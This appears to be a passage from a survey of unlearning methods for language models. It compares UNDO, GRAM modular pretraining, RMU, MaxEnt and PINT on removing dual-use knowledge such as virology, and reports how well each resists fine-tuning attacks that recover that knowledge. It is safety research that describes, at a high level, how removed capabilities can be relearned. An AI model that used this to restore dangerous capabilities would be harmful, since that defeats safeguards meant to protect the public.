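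UNDO did less well in a more realistic test on WMDP. Lee and colleagues shrank every weight of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, without adding noise, and then distilled. This made RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the distillation was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

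One of the experimenters has since argued that it may be impossible to remove a capability robustly after training without much damage to the model. Because the same weights support many behaviours, removing one capability would mean reorganizing structure that others depend on, and the damage would grow with the amount of structure changed. Robust removal would therefore require a certain amount of damage, though that damage would not guarantee it. The experimenter makes an exception for sparse models that people fully understand, and accepts that suppression may be enough against weaker attackers.

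The oracle experiment supports the narrower conclusion that matching outputs is not enough. It doesn't rule out methods that find and change the weights holding the knowledge. Half of the training text was in Korean, so the model's ability in Korean presumably involved much more of the model than a handful of facts would. Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birth years also suggests that ordinary methods can delete some recently learned facts. The broader claim remains a conjecture, although it fits the repeated failures to delete older knowledge.

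### Keeping the knowledge separate from the start

A developer who decides before pretraining which knowledge may have to go can keep it in separate parts of the model. This is the idea behind GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. They add a small module to every MLP layer for each dual-use subject, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses. The layer's output is

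$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the ordinary MLP, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper during pretraining, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module learns from every virology batch, but the core learns from only some of them, half in the main experiment. On general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it. After training, the developer can remove the virology module for most users and keep it for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of modules.

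Roland and colleagues measure performance by a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 means that a model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Their first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. "Filtering" means training a separate model for each combination of topics. "LoRA" means training one model on filtered data, then adding a small removable adapter for each topic.

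| Method | Other stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw because stories on different topics share much of their language. GRAM's results are close to those of filtering in every column, whereas fine-tuning almost completely reverses MaxEnt.

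GRAM isolates special topics better when its core learns from text on them less often, but this also reduces some of the model's general ability. When Roland and colleagues let the core learn from all batches of this text instead of none, the score on other stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97. But the score on removed topics after fine-tuning also rose, from 0.78 to 0.97, so the modules no longer isolated the knowledge.

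The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. GRAM again performed about as well as separately filtered models and was about as resistant to fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attack used only half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover part of the capability even from filtered models.

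GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, and both scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM scored 0.60, with only a small loss on general text. The proposed explanation is that once a module has specialized in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

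Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further its score on the removed subjects fell below that of an ordinary model of the same size. But they point out that larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and have not tested whether the trend continues in the far larger models that companies sell.

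A harder limit is that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns. Removing a virology module, for instance, would leave whatever the model's core had learned about viruses from general biology. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

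The experiments measured next-token prediction rather than answers to questions, and the only method they included for unlearning a finished model was MaxEnt, so they did not test RMU. It is also unknown whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. But GRAM does avoid one cause of RMU's gibberish, because its training does not push activations toward a meaningless target.

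### What each method costs

The last column of the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different models and measures.

| Method | Compute | Data | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMU | One extra pass over the texts, then 150 updates | Forget and retain texts | MMLU 58.5 → 57.1, or 52.5 with overlapping texts |
| PINT | About twice RMU's time per update | Forget and retain texts | MMLU 75.2 → 75.0 on Llama-3-70B |
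| UNDO | 60–80% of retraining, at its strongest setting | Labels for about 0.01% of the pretraining text, plus much unlabelled text | MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma-2-2B, at a weaker setting |
| GRAM | One ordinary pretraining run | Subject labels before pretraining, though some may be missing | Compute ratio of 0.94 on other stories |

PINT still needs little compute. Unlearning WMDP's biology from Zephyr took 24 minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 13 for RMU. PINT's memory use grows with the square of the number of forget positions in a batch, because it compares every pair, but this added only a few gigabytes in the largest experiments.

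UNDO would take too much compute to be practical for a large model in most cases. It is much easier to justify when a company already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning the large model first takes little extra compute.

GRAM used a fifth of the compute that filtering needed to produce five versions of the model. Its four modules added about 197 million parameters to the 800-million-parameter model, although most users would not need them all switched on. The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining, so GRAM can't help a private person who asks for their data to be removed from a finished model.
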